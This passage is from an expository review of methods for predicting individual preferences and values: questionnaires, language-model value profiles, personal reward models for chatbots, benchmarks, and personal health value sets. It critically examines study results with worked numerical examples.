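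Basic collaborative filtering can't predict a rating for something nobody has rated, such as next Friday's card evening. To predict that rating, the model needs a way to use a description of the evening, and a language model can help with that.

### Nineteen values in social media posts

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, combined a language model with a short questionnaire to predict which values a particular person would see in a social media post. They had 281 Americans install a browser extension that collected posts from their X feeds, then chose about 5,200 public, comprehensible posts, making sure to include some for the rarer values.

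Then 1,079 Americans rated 30 posts each, which produced 32,370 sets of ratings for 5,211 posts. The ratings covered the 19 values in Schwartz's revised theory, on a scale from 0 (the post does not reflect this value) to 6 (it reflects it strongly). To save time, raters first marked whether a post was about outcomes for oneself or for others, then marked groups of values, and scored only the values in those groups. A single different choice early on could therefore change several ratings.

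Raters practised on four invented posts and had to pass a short test, but they still agreed little. The average rank correlation between two raters' rankings of the 19 values for the same post was only .201. Some raters' comments show how they came to differ. When an American football player thanked his fourth-grade teacher in a post, one rater wrote about thanking the people who inspire us, which the researchers link to dependability and caring, while another saw a story about the player's success.

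For eight of the 19 values, how strongly raters held the value predicted how readily they saw it in posts. The eight included achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, but not hedonism, the value closest to enjoyment of life. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. About one of 19 tests would be significant by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain all eight. But a significant link can be too weak to improve predictions much, as the research on traits and harm ratings showed.

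### Twenty-five calibration questions

The questionnaire had to distinguish between people with as few questions as possible. In a pilot study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, giving 570 combinations of a post and a value. Epstein and colleagues subtracted the average rating of each combination, so that only the disagreement remained, and then looked for hidden dimensions in that disagreement. They kept the first 25 dimensions and, for each one, turned the combination with the largest weight into a question. One question asks how far a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays reflects hedonism, and another asks how far it reflects novelty.

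The 25 dimensions accounted for 86 per cent of the disagreement in the pilot. If the raters had answered at random, the first 25 dimensions would still have covered about 60 per cent, because 51 people can't differ along more than 50 dimensions once the averages are removed. The raters answered only once, so some questions may separate people by a passing mood. The method is designed to find disagreement, without trying to cover every value, so no question is about humility, even though it was one of the values that divided raters most.

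Other evidence supports asking about things that divide people. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Kanclerz and colleagues found in 2021 that predictions using even a few of a person's answers about highly controversial texts beat those of a general model.

Epstein and colleagues then built the predictor in two stages. First they selected, from 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each, the 600 on which raters agreed most, and trained a shared model, based on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, to reproduce the average ratings. Next they trained a random forest for each of the 19 values. Each forest uses the shared model's predictions for a post and one person's answers to the 25 questions to predict the rating that person would give.

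A tree in the forest for caring might first check whether the shared model predicts a high score, and then whether this person saw caring in a post about health care for veterans. The forest averages 500 such trees. The model is partly shared because everyone uses the same forests, with their own 25 answers as settings. Adding a user requires no new training.

### How much the personal answers added

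The researchers tested the predictions on 1,496 posts that they had kept out of the training data.

| What they compared with each rater's answers | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | .165 |
| One other rater | .201 |
| The average of the other raters | .260 |
| Trained GPT-4o (shared model) | .294 |
| Trained GPT-4o and the 25 answers (personalised model) | .334 |

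Epstein and colleagues emphasise that people agreed with the personalised model 66 per cent more than with one another (.334 against .201). But the shared model accounted for .093 of this .133 improvement. Personalising added only .040, a gain of 14 per cent over the shared model. Agreement with another rater is a low baseline, as the party example showed.

Even the .040 gain may not come entirely from knowing the person. The forests learned from individual ratings of about 3,000 posts, while GPT-4o learned from averages for only 600, so the forests may also have corrected errors that GPT-4o made for everyone. Testing a forest without the 25 answers, or with another person's answers, would show how much of the gain came from such corrections, but the researchers report neither test.

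They also tested the forests on new posts but not on new people, so the forests had already learned from the same raters' judgements of other posts. A set of 25 answers can identify almost anyone, so a forest could have learned the habits of particular raters, as it could have with rare combinations of demographic attributes. The study is therefore better evidence that the method works for people already in the data than that it works for a new user with 25 answers.

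The shared model probably had room to improve too. By the square-root rule used earlier, if two raters correlate at .201, the best possible shared model would correlate with each of them at about .45. This estimate is rough because the rule works poorly for rankings with many ties. The same arithmetic gives a correlation of .33 between one rater and the average of five others, but the study found .26 with a similar number.

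The correlations tend to understate agreement because most posts reflect only a few values, so most ratings are 0. Suppose one rater gives 1 to caring, another gives 1 to tolerance, and both give 0 to everything else. They agree on 17 of the 19 values, but their correlation is slightly negative. If both give 0 throughout, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the researchers had to leave the pair out. These problems affect every row of the table, so the differences between rows are more informative than the size of the correlations. Without a retest, we also can't tell how close .334 is to the highest correlation that the raters' own consistency would allow.

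The larger problem for advice software is that seeing a value in a post is different from having that value promoted or demoted in one's own life. Daniel can see that a post about a poker night is about pleasure and still hate poker. The raters could also mark a value as relevant whether the post supported or opposed it, so their ratings don't distinguish promotion from demotion.

The method could still be adapted to value impact. A pilot group would say how each of 30 evenings would affect their own enjoyment, and the evenings they disagreed about would become the questions for new users. If the group rated every evening twice, researchers could choose evenings on which people differed in the same way both times.

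### Showing a language model someone's past answers

A simpler method is to put a person's past answers into a language model's prompt. Dobrinoiu and colleagues tried this with their five annotators, who had hardly agreed on the values in the comments about energy policy. They had a small Llama model from Meta predict which of 20 groups of values each annotator would find in each comment. When the model had no information about the annotator, its F1 score averaged .217 out of 1.

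The researchers then added the annotator's own notes on the comment's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, along with nine similar comments that the same person had annotated. The average score rose to .351. Scores improved for all five people, from .164 to .291 for one and from .228 to .444 for another. When the prompt included only one of the four kinds of notes, the average stayed between .22 and .25. Using 14 similar comments instead of nine did not help further.

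Dobrinoiu and colleagues conclude that the four kinds of notes together capture how a person interprets values. But the nine examples also included the person's own value labels, and the model may have relied partly on those. The study also didn't test whether one annotator's examples help predict another's labels, so some of the gain may come from seeing how people in general do the task, such as how many values they usually list. The method is impractical as it stands, because the annotator has to make four kinds of notes on a new comment before the model predicts a fifth.

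*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected richer examples from 32 trained evaluators, who compared pairs of chatbot answers and could prefer either or neither. Afterwards, they watched a replay and explained their decisions aloud. Language models then predicted an evaluator's other choices using one to eight examples. The largest gain in accuracy over a model with no examples was 9.9 percentage points, but this was the best of many combinations of model, number of examples and type of information.

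The spoken explanations improved predictions most, while records of what evaluators had clicked and how long they had looked at it often made predictions worse. If the same holds for evenings out, asking Daniel why he disliked one card game could help predict his judgements more than tracking how he uses the app. Explanations take more effort to collect, though. In the study by He and colleagues, evaluators who often departed from the consensus were also harder to predict.

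### Value profiles in plain language

A value profile is a short description, in ordinary words, of what someone cares about. Daniel's might be "He likes small groups and dislikes competition." In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model read some of a person's ratings and write the profile. A second model read the profile but not the ratings, and predicted how the person would answer other questions.

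They trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so the results apply to new people. To measure how useful a profile was, they compared the model's log loss with and without it:

information in the profile = log loss without it − log loss with it

They did the same for the ratings the first model had used to write the profile. On each of the four larger datasets, the profiles kept more than 70 per cent of the information in the ratings. Three of these datasets concern differences between people, and cover American political opinions, hate speech and the toxicity of chatbot conversations. In the fourth, the "raters" were values, rights and duties. Profiles predicted better than demographic facts for hate speech and toxicity, but not for political opinions, where party and ideology are very informative.

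The result was weaker for the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected, where a written list of a person's values kept only about 36 per cent of the improvement that came from the person's own ratings. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and Sorensen and colleagues had trained their second model to use profiles. They also found that larger language models wrote more useful profiles, so profiles written by newer models may keep more of the improvement.

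For some questions, a handful of profiles is enough. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 100 profiles and searched for small sets that would work for all raters, matching each rater to the profile that best predicted their answers. Two profiles kept 60 per cent of the usable information about toxicity ratings and 51 per cent for political opinions, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. One of the two toxicity profiles described someone with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other described someone sensitive to potential harm. Hate speech ratings were harder to reduce to a few profiles. If people's enjoyment of evenings out followed the same pattern as the toxicity ratings, an app would only need to ask Daniel enough questions to choose between eight profiles.

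However, these profiles used more than a few answers. People in the three datasets had given about 40 to 400 ratings each on average, and typically about half of those went into the profile. The researchers leave it to future work to test how well a profile based on five or ten answers works.

The main attraction of a written profile is that its owner can read and correct it. *SteerEval* (2026) makes the same point about recommendation systems, where such profiles are about as accurate as older methods and may help most with new users. If Daniel's profile says he dislikes company, he can change it to say he dislikes competition. Such mistakes are likely because different sets of values could explain the same ratings. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that some people won't want software to infer their values at all, and suggest that letting people write their own profiles may be better.

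### Choosing the next question from the last answer

The best second question to ask a person may depend on their first answer, which a fixed questionnaire can't take into account. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) built a system that describes a person with 32 numbers and tracks how uncertain each one is. After each answer, the system updates the numbers and looks for the question that should reveal most about the answers it still has to predict. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first was expected to reveal. The system then uses the numbers to adjust the internal workings of a language model so that it answers more as that person would.

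Xu and colleagues tested the system on 848 Americans and Britons from the World Values Survey, none of whom were in the training data. One answer gave 43.5 per cent of the improvement that a person's full set of answers would have given, and two gave 70.1 per cent. The system stopped after about eight of 131 possible questions, which gave 93.5 per cent. On a second survey, about beliefs and opinions, eight questions gave only 62.5 per cent.

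These percentages are shares of a small improvement. On the first survey, a standard adaptive test reached at most 42.2 per cent, 51 percentage points behind the new system, but the new system made only 1.65 more correct predictions per hundred. The full set of answers must therefore have raised accuracy by only about three percentage points.

Personalising also made some predictions worse. On the second survey, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points for answers where the person agreed with the majority, although gains on minority answers outweighed this loss. This happened even though Xu and colleagues had moved each person's numbers towards the average, much as partial pooling does.

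The questions in these surveys are about general attitudes, such as whether religion is important in one's life. Xu and colleagues caution that general values predict everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a specific context. A couple of answers might show fairly accurately how religious and traditional Daniel is, but not that he hates losing at cards.

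## Shared and personal preference models for language models

Researchers who train chatbots have tried partly shared models on thousands of people. Their participants usually choose between two answers to the same prompt, so they judge replies rather than situations such as an evening with friends. But an advice app would need much the same designs, and the results show how much predictions improve in practice when a model is given the identity of the person choosing.

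### How companies use a reward model

A company trains a reward model on people's choices between answers, then uses the model's scores in place of human judgement. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and the software shows the user only the highest-scoring one.

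The usual reward model is shared across users because it reads the prompt and the answer but nothing about the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one user prefers a formal answer, another prefers a casual one, and the model scores the two answers nearly equally.

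### What the large datasets show about users

Most work on personal reward models starts from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored 68,371 answers. They began each conversation by writing a prompt and rating up to four answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They also described their backgrounds and what they wanted from an AI system.

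People in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has ratings from only one person. If two people's ratings differ, the difference may come from the people or from what they asked about.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a larger dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median person made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM.

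They also ran a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's average positions varied widely within every country. Some of this variation must be due to chance, because each person made only about seven choices on each of the two main dimensions. If everyone had picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular answers, scored 0, 0.5 and 1, their averages would have had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

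The language models varied much less than the people did. Answers in English from 21 models matched the preferences of only 41 per cent of participants. This limits what a dataset can reveal, since nobody can show a preference for a religious answer if all four options are secular. To test the effect of this limit, Zhang and colleagues replaced the human choices in PRISM with those of an AI judge that consistently favoured one value. Models trained on PRISM's original answers hardly learned to favour that value. Models trained on four deliberately different answers to each prompt, all written by a single model, beat their untrained versions about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Community Alignment uses this more varied kind of answer.

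A newer dataset, *PLURAL* (2026), has about 18,000 rows for each of India and Brazil. *PLURAL* also objects that PRISM leans heavily towards Western countries.

### Giving the model information about the user

One way to personalise a reward model is to add the user's past choices or a written profile to its input. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several such methods. One, SynthesizeMe, writes a description of the user from their choices and uses a language model to predict which answer that person would prefer. Another, GPO, trains on many users so that it can learn from a new user's choices given in its input.

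Poddar and colleagues introduced a different design in 2024, in which the model infers a hidden variable for each user. It works in three steps:

1. A network called an encoder reads pairs of answers that Daniel has compared, along with his choices.
2. It turns them into a short list of numbers, with a measure of uncertainty for each.
3. The reward model uses these numbers, the prompt and an answer to predict how much Daniel would like that answer.

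Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together, so the numbers come to represent whatever helps predict people's choices. Designers don't have to specify in advance that some users like jokes and others like bullet points. The model can be applied to a new user without further training, as long as the encoder is given some of that user's choices. However, the encoder can end up producing numbers that don't depend on the user. Lee and colleagues point out that this tends to happen when each person has supplied few choices.

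A factorised reward model keeps the personal part simpler. It gives each answer several component scores, which are the same for everyone, and adds them up with weights that belong to the user:

user's score = weight 1 × component 1 + weight 2 × component 2 + …

Suppose there are only two components, brevity and warmth, and a user asks for advice after a bad job interview. Answer A is short and plain, and answer B is long and kind. Ruth's weights are 0.3 for brevity and 0.7 for warmth, while Daniel's are 0.8 and 0.2.

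| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Ruth's score | Daniel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 |

Ruth should prefer B and Daniel should prefer A, although the model rates each answer's brevity and warmth the same for both people. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Ruth would choose B 82 per cent of the time and Daniel would choose A 73 per cent of the time. A shared model that averaged their weights would score A at 2.1 and B at 2.35, so it would wrongly predict that Daniel prefers B.

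If the weights must add up to 1, the model needs to learn only one number about each user. If w is the weight on brevity, A's lead over B is 2w − 3(1 − w) = 5w − 3. A scores higher when w is above 0.6, so if Daniel chooses A once, his weight is probably above that. His choices between other pairs would narrow the range.

Real components, like the hidden dimensions in people's ratings, have no names until researchers label them. Many methods also forbid negative weights, so they can't represent someone who finds warmth irritating unless another component rewards coldness. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction.

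### Tracking uncertainty about the weights

Most factorised models estimate a single set of weights for Daniel, whether he has made three choices or 300. The April 2026 method by Lee and colleagues instead describes each user with a bell curve along every dimension of a shared space. The centre of the curve is the best estimate of the user's position, and its width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

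Each of Daniel's choices gives its own estimate and variance, and the method combines them so that clearer choices count for more:

combined estimate = sum of (estimate / variance) / sum of (1 / variance)

Suppose one choice gives an estimate of 0.8 for a person's position on some dimension, with a variance of 0.04, and a less revealing choice gives 0.4, with a variance of 0.16. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined estimate of (20 + 2.5) / (25 + 6.25) = 0.72, much closer to the estimate from the more revealing choice. The combined variance is 1 / 31.25 = 0.032.

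Each component has a bell curve in the same space and gets more weight the better its curve matches Daniel's in position and width. Because everyone shares the components, the model only has to use a new user's few choices to place that user among patterns it has already learned. Partial pooling helps new users for a similar reason.

The method also makes less confident predictions when the components favour different options. In the interview example, brevity favours A by 2 points and warmth favours B by 3. With Daniel's weights, A's average lead is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and the variance around that average is 0.8 × (2 − 1)² + 0.2 × (−3 − 1)² = 4. The method divides the lead by √(1 + π × variance / 8) = 1.60, which reduces it to 0.62 and lowers the predicted chance that Daniel chooses A from 73 to 65 per cent.

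This correction mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. It would make the prediction for Daniel less confident even if we knew his weights exactly, because he cares about both brevity and warmth. The rule for combining choices has the opposite weakness: each additional choice narrows the combined curve, even if it contradicts the earlier ones. So the method handles scarce data better than it handles a user's inconsistent choices.

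Its probabilities were nevertheless more accurate on PRISM. The average gap between predicted probabilities and how often people made those choices was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a shared model. Making all the shared model's predictions less confident might have achieved some of this improvement without personalisation, but Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Gains with real and simulated users

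The table shows how often shared and personal models correctly predicted choices that researchers had kept out of training. Guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

| Test | Users | Comparisons to learn from, per user | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (Lee and colleagues) | 1,246 real people | About 9 | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (Lee and colleagues) | 40 real people | 150, or 50 for new users | 60.9% | 62.9% |
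| PersonalLLM (Lee and colleagues) | 2,000 simulated users | 45, or 9 for new users | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Community Alignment (Eldagla and colleagues) | 200 real people | About 135 | 67% | 67% |
| Invented personas (Eldagla and colleagues) | 60 simulated users | Fewer than 240 | 52% | 91% |

Personal models gained between 5 and 39 percentage points with simulated users, but at most 2 points with real ones. The simulated users suit these methods unusually well. Each user in PersonalLLM scores answers with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, and factorised models assume that people's preferences take this form. These users also never misread an answer or change their minds.

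Even the gain of 1.7 points on PRISM may not come from using the user's own choices. The personal model also differs from the shared one in other ways, such as having 12 components instead of one score. Replacing the user's choices with another person's would show how much of the gain depends on them, but Lee and colleagues don't report this test. On the same data, the hidden-variable method of Poddar and colleagues scored 59.2 per cent, slightly worse than the shared model.

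Eldagla and colleagues tested directly whether personal weights improve accuracy. They split each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation from it, then set all the deviations to zero after training and tested the model again. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on Community Alignment, and the personal part had no reliable benefit on PRISM either. The model was still about 3 points more accurate than the general-purpose reward model it started from, so it had learned from these users' choices, but only what they had in common.

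Too few comparisons per person doesn't easily explain this result, because the personal part made no difference even for people with at least 250. For new users, learning a personal deviation from the shared weights with only five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone, and the difference disappeared with more comparisons. Similar answers can't be the whole explanation either, because Community Alignment offers people deliberately varied ones.

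The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. It found them in the invented personas, and in PRISM after the researchers artificially added two groups with opposite tastes. But it uses a fixed language model to represent the answers, and that model may miss details that divide people. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that weaker preferences, or ones that take another form, could still exist.

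They also found that a formatting error had inflated the results of LoRe, an earlier factorised method. Its published code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. When the error was corrected, accuracy fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the general-purpose reward model.

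None of these studies reports asking real users to judge the same pair twice, so we don't know how close 60 or 67 per cent is to the highest accuracy a model could reach. If people repeated their choices 70 per cent of the time, and each choice had the same independent chance of going against their usual view, a perfect personal model would predict about 82 per cent of choices correctly. If they repeated only 55 per cent of their choices, it would predict about 66 per cent correctly, and the models in the table would have almost no room to improve.

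### Asking the users themselves

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested personal chatbots on the people they were made for. About two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was a standard version of Meta's Llama, and the second was the same kind of model with a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers trained the third on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the fourth on the same ratings but with a few personal settings for each user. They trained both chatbots directly, without a separate reward model.

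| Chatbot | Share of first choices after one answer | Rating compared with standard chatbot, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |
| Everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Everyone's ratings and personal settings | 31.8% | +5.8 |

Training on everyone's ratings provided three-quarters of the improvement in ratings, and the personal settings added only about 1.5 points. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM, so more data might have helped. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot trained on everyone's ratings may already have been partly personal. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, a shared model can learn to give it whenever someone asks about religion.

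Answer length and model size weaken the evidence against written descriptions. The chatbots that used descriptions gave the shortest answers, and participants preferred longer ones. After the researchers allowed for length, the descriptions no longer made people significantly less likely to choose a chatbot. The models were also small, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of a description.

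The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. When it read the participant's four conversations and ranked the chatbots, it picked the person's favourite 40 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Kirk and colleagues treat this as a ceiling, but people gave both answers in the same session, so the 69 per cent figure doesn't show whether they would choose the same chatbot a week later.

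GPT-4o's rankings, averaged over everyone, were very close to the human ones. But they placed the chatbot trained only on everyone's ratings slightly above the one with personal settings, although people preferred the personalised one. Simulating users with GPT-4o may be good enough for finding a generally popular chatbot, but here it was wrong about whether personalising helped.

### Personalized RewardBench

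*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise the answer that suits a particular user. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. An existing dataset provided a list of what each person wanted from an answer. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to meet these criteria and another to avoid them, and the reward model had to pick the one that met them.

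Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and scored every answer from 1 to 5. The intended winners averaged 4.8 to 4.9 for meeting the user's criteria, and the intended losers averaged about 1.5. The researchers rewrote answers that the annotators found unsatisfactory, and a final checker approved the results. The people who asked the questions took no part in this check, so it confirms only that the answers follow or avoid the criteria as planned, not that those people would prefer the intended winners.

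No model scored above 76 per cent in any of the three subject areas. Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers, did best, scoring 72 to 76 per cent. Ma and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to personalise, but the models received no information about the user in this main test. The scores therefore mostly show how well a model can predict people's choices from general good judgement. This works to some extent because many people want the same things, such as practical advice. The losing answers were also somewhat worse by general standards, averaging 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness against 4.9 to 5.0 for the winning ones.

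Adding the user's past questions to the input usually made ordinary reward models less accurate, because they had not been trained to use them. The models did better when a separate model first turned the past questions into a list of what the user probably wanted. Gemini-3-Flash was right 98 to 99 per cent of the time when it received the true criteria. This shows that the pairs are easy to judge once the criteria are known, but it does not measure the limit on accuracy set by how consistently real users choose.

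The benchmark has only one question from each user and none of their choices between answers, so Ma and colleagues had to change the hidden-variable method and one of the factorised methods to work from a profile instead. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well those two methods learn from choices.

The researchers offer only thin evidence for their further claim that the benchmark is a guide to which reward models will produce better chatbots. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score and by the quality of the answers each model led to, and the two rankings correlated at only .26 to .37. With six models, a correlation must reach about .89 to be statistically significant.

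### Matching a user, a population or a range of views

A chatbot can respond to disagreement between people without trying to infer each person's preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews 70 works on how language models can reflect differences in human preferences. It distinguishes presenting a range of reasonable views from matching how common each view is in a population, and treats matching an individual user's preferences as a neighbouring field. These three aims require different evidence.

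To show that a model matches Daniel, researchers need to hold back some of his choices between answers and test the model on them. The model should predict these choices better than a shared model does, and better than it would with another user's settings. Having Daniel make the same choices again would show how much room for improvement is left.

To show that a model matches a population, researchers need a good sample of a named group and the share of people who give each answer. With 100 respondents, a share of 60 per cent is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so it is hard to show that a model matches a small group. Researchers also need more than one overall measure of error. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers, and a model that predicts 70, 30 and 0. The model misplaces only 10 per cent of the responses, but it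 leaves out a view that one person in ten holds. A model can also match a whole population while reversing the differences between groups within it, because the errors cancel out.

A chatbot that varies its answers at random to match the split of opinion in a population suits fewer people than one that always gives the most popular answer. For the same reason, a shared model predicted reactions to the party better than a random stranger's answer did.

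To show that a model presents a range of reasonable views, researchers need people to say which views they hold and which they consider defensible. They can then measure coverage, the share of those views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's views that people support. Suppose people support four views about whether to lend money to a relative. If a model offers five views, including three of those four, its coverage is 75 per cent and its validity is 60 per cent. Offering more views can raise coverage, but adding views that nobody supports lowers validity. Researchers also have to count two wordings of the same view as one.

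Wu and Bodhwani include another aim, answering from a specified perspective, such as that of a country or a religious group. The model's answers must move closer to what members of that group say when researchers ask them, because answers that merely change with the instruction may be moving towards a stereotype.

Advice software mainly needs to predict how the individual user would judge a situation. Daniel, for example, wants to know whether he would enjoy the card evening. If the software has too little information about him to predict that, it could instead tell him that some people enjoy the company while others find that the competition spoils the evening. Daniel knows he hates losing, so he can work out which view he would probably share.

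## Deciding whether one model is good enough

Learning from Daniel's answers takes up his time and gives a company a record of what he likes, so an app should ask for them only if they improve its advice enough. Researchers need four numbers to judge this:

- the shared model's accuracy
- the ceiling, which they estimate by asking people the same questions again
- the personal model's accuracy after a stated number of answers from a new user
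- both models' accuracy for the tenth of people whom the shared model serves worst

Suppose a shared model predicts 70 per cent of people's labels correctly, and the highest achievable accuracy is 85 per cent. Suppose also that a personal model, after 25 answers from each person, predicts 76 per cent correctly. For the tenth of people the shared model predicts least accurately, the personal model raises accuracy from 45 to 68 per cent.

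The shared model is 15 points below the ceiling, so there is room for improvement. If the gap were two points, researchers could stop at the shared model. The personal model closes six of the 15 points, and the fourth number shows who benefits.

| People | Shared model | Personal model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-served tenth | 45% | 68% | 23 points |
| Everyone else | 72.8% | 76.9% | 4.1 points |
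| All | 70% | 76% | 6 points |

Whether this is worth 25 questions depends on how often the app gives advice and how much a mistake matters. If a wrong prediction is as much trouble to a user as answering ten questions, the 25 questions are worth asking once they prevent 2.5 mistakes. That takes about 11 predictions for someone in the worst-served tenth (2.5 / 0.23) and about 61 for anyone else (2.5 / 0.041). An app that gives advice every week should probably personalise, and one that people use twice a year should not, except perhaps for the worst-served tenth.

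The app could also ask everyone five questions, then ask the other 20 only of people whose answers the shared model got wrong at least three times. This rule would pick out 59 per cent of the worst-served tenth and 13 per cent of the others, if everyone within each group were equally predictable. The average user would then answer eight or nine questions instead of 25.

### Why a small average gain can be enough

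If a personal model gives no improvement for 95 per cent of people but raises accuracy for the rest from 30 to 70 per cent, average accuracy rises by only two points. A designer who saw only the average might drop the personal model, even though it would make the app useful to people it usually misleads. The shared model also keeps making mistakes about the same people, such as the 40 who disliked the party.

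Researchers can easily mismeasure the worst-served tenth, though. Suppose a shared model is right 70 per cent of the time for every person, and researchers test it on 20 answers from each. The tenth with the lowest scores would average about 51 per cent by chance. On 20 new answers from each of them, the shared model would be right about 70 per cent of the time. A personal model that was no more accurate, if tested only on the new answers, would therefore seem to have helped them by 19 points. To avoid this error, researchers should use half of each person's test answers to find the worst-served tenth and the other half to compare the models.

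They should also identify the tenth of users for whom the personal model is least accurate, who may be different people. Partial pooling and similar methods can make predictions worse for some users even when they improve the average.

### When better questions or group models would do more

Other combinations of the four numbers point to different remedies. All of these figures are invented.

| Shared | Ceiling | Personal, 25 answers | Worst tenth | Best next step |
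|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 85% | 83% | 75% to 76% | Keep the shared model |
| 70% | 72% | 71% | 60% to 62% | Ask clearer questions |
| 70% | 85% | 71% | 45% to 47% | Improve the descriptions, or choose more revealing questions |
| 70% | 85% | 76% | 45% to 68% | Personalise |

In the second row, people are so inconsistent that even a perfect personal model could gain only two points. A clearer question or a fuller description might make their answers more consistent, which would raise the ceiling for every kind of model. In the third row, the room for improvement is large, but the 25 answers don't capture what the shared model is missing.

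A group model gives the same prediction to everyone in a group, such as people who dislike competition. It is the better choice if it comes close to the personal model with far fewer questions. If three questions were enough to place Daniel in a group and reach 75 per cent, the other 22 would add only one point. Group models are also useful when each person can supply little data. But the groups must reflect how people judge, and age, sex and education have usually been poor guides to that.

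### One set of health values for a whole country

Health economists have faced this choice for decades. To compare a drug that relieves pain with one that helps people walk, they need to put a value on states of health. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, describes health in five areas: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each area has five levels of difficulty, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states. A value set gives each state a number, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and negative numbers are worse than being dead. Multiplying a state's value by the years someone spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs.

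The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, uses one national value set. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains that the previous set relied on data from the early 1990s. NICE replaced that set in 2026, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* from the ABPI, the drug industry's trade body. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports that the worst health state has a value of −0.567 in the new set.

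The choice of average has large consequences. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* found that the new values increased the QALYs from life-extending cancer treatments by 12.5 per cent on average. For non-cancer treatments that improve life without prolonging it, the new values reduced QALYs by 37.5 per cent. NICE reports an average rise of 59 per cent in the cost per QALY for medicines that don't affect how long people live.

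A newer method gives each person their own value set. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *A new method for valuing health*, developed it for interviews, and Schneider, van Hout and colleagues (2022), in *The Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) tool*, turned it into an online survey. People rate how much health someone loses at each level of difficulty, then say how important each of the five kinds of problem is. Finally, they compare bad states with being dead. The formula is

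value = 1 − a × (sum of weight × loss)

The weights add up to 1, the loss runs from 0 (no problems) to 1 (extreme problems), and a is the distance between full health and the worst state on that person's scale.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both give pain a weight of 0.30 and anxiety 0.15, and both put the loss at 0.5 for moderate problems and 0.1 for slight ones. Moderate pain with slight anxiety then totals 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.165. Daniel thinks a state with a total of 0.8 is as bad as being dead, so his a is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Ruth prefers the worst state to being dead and values it at 0.2, so her a is 0.8. Their values for the moderate state are fairly close, at 0.79 for Daniel and 0.87 for Ruth. But Daniel values the worst state at −0.25, so ten years in it would count as a loss of 2.5 QALYs by his values and a gain of 2 by hers.

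### How far individuals depart from the average

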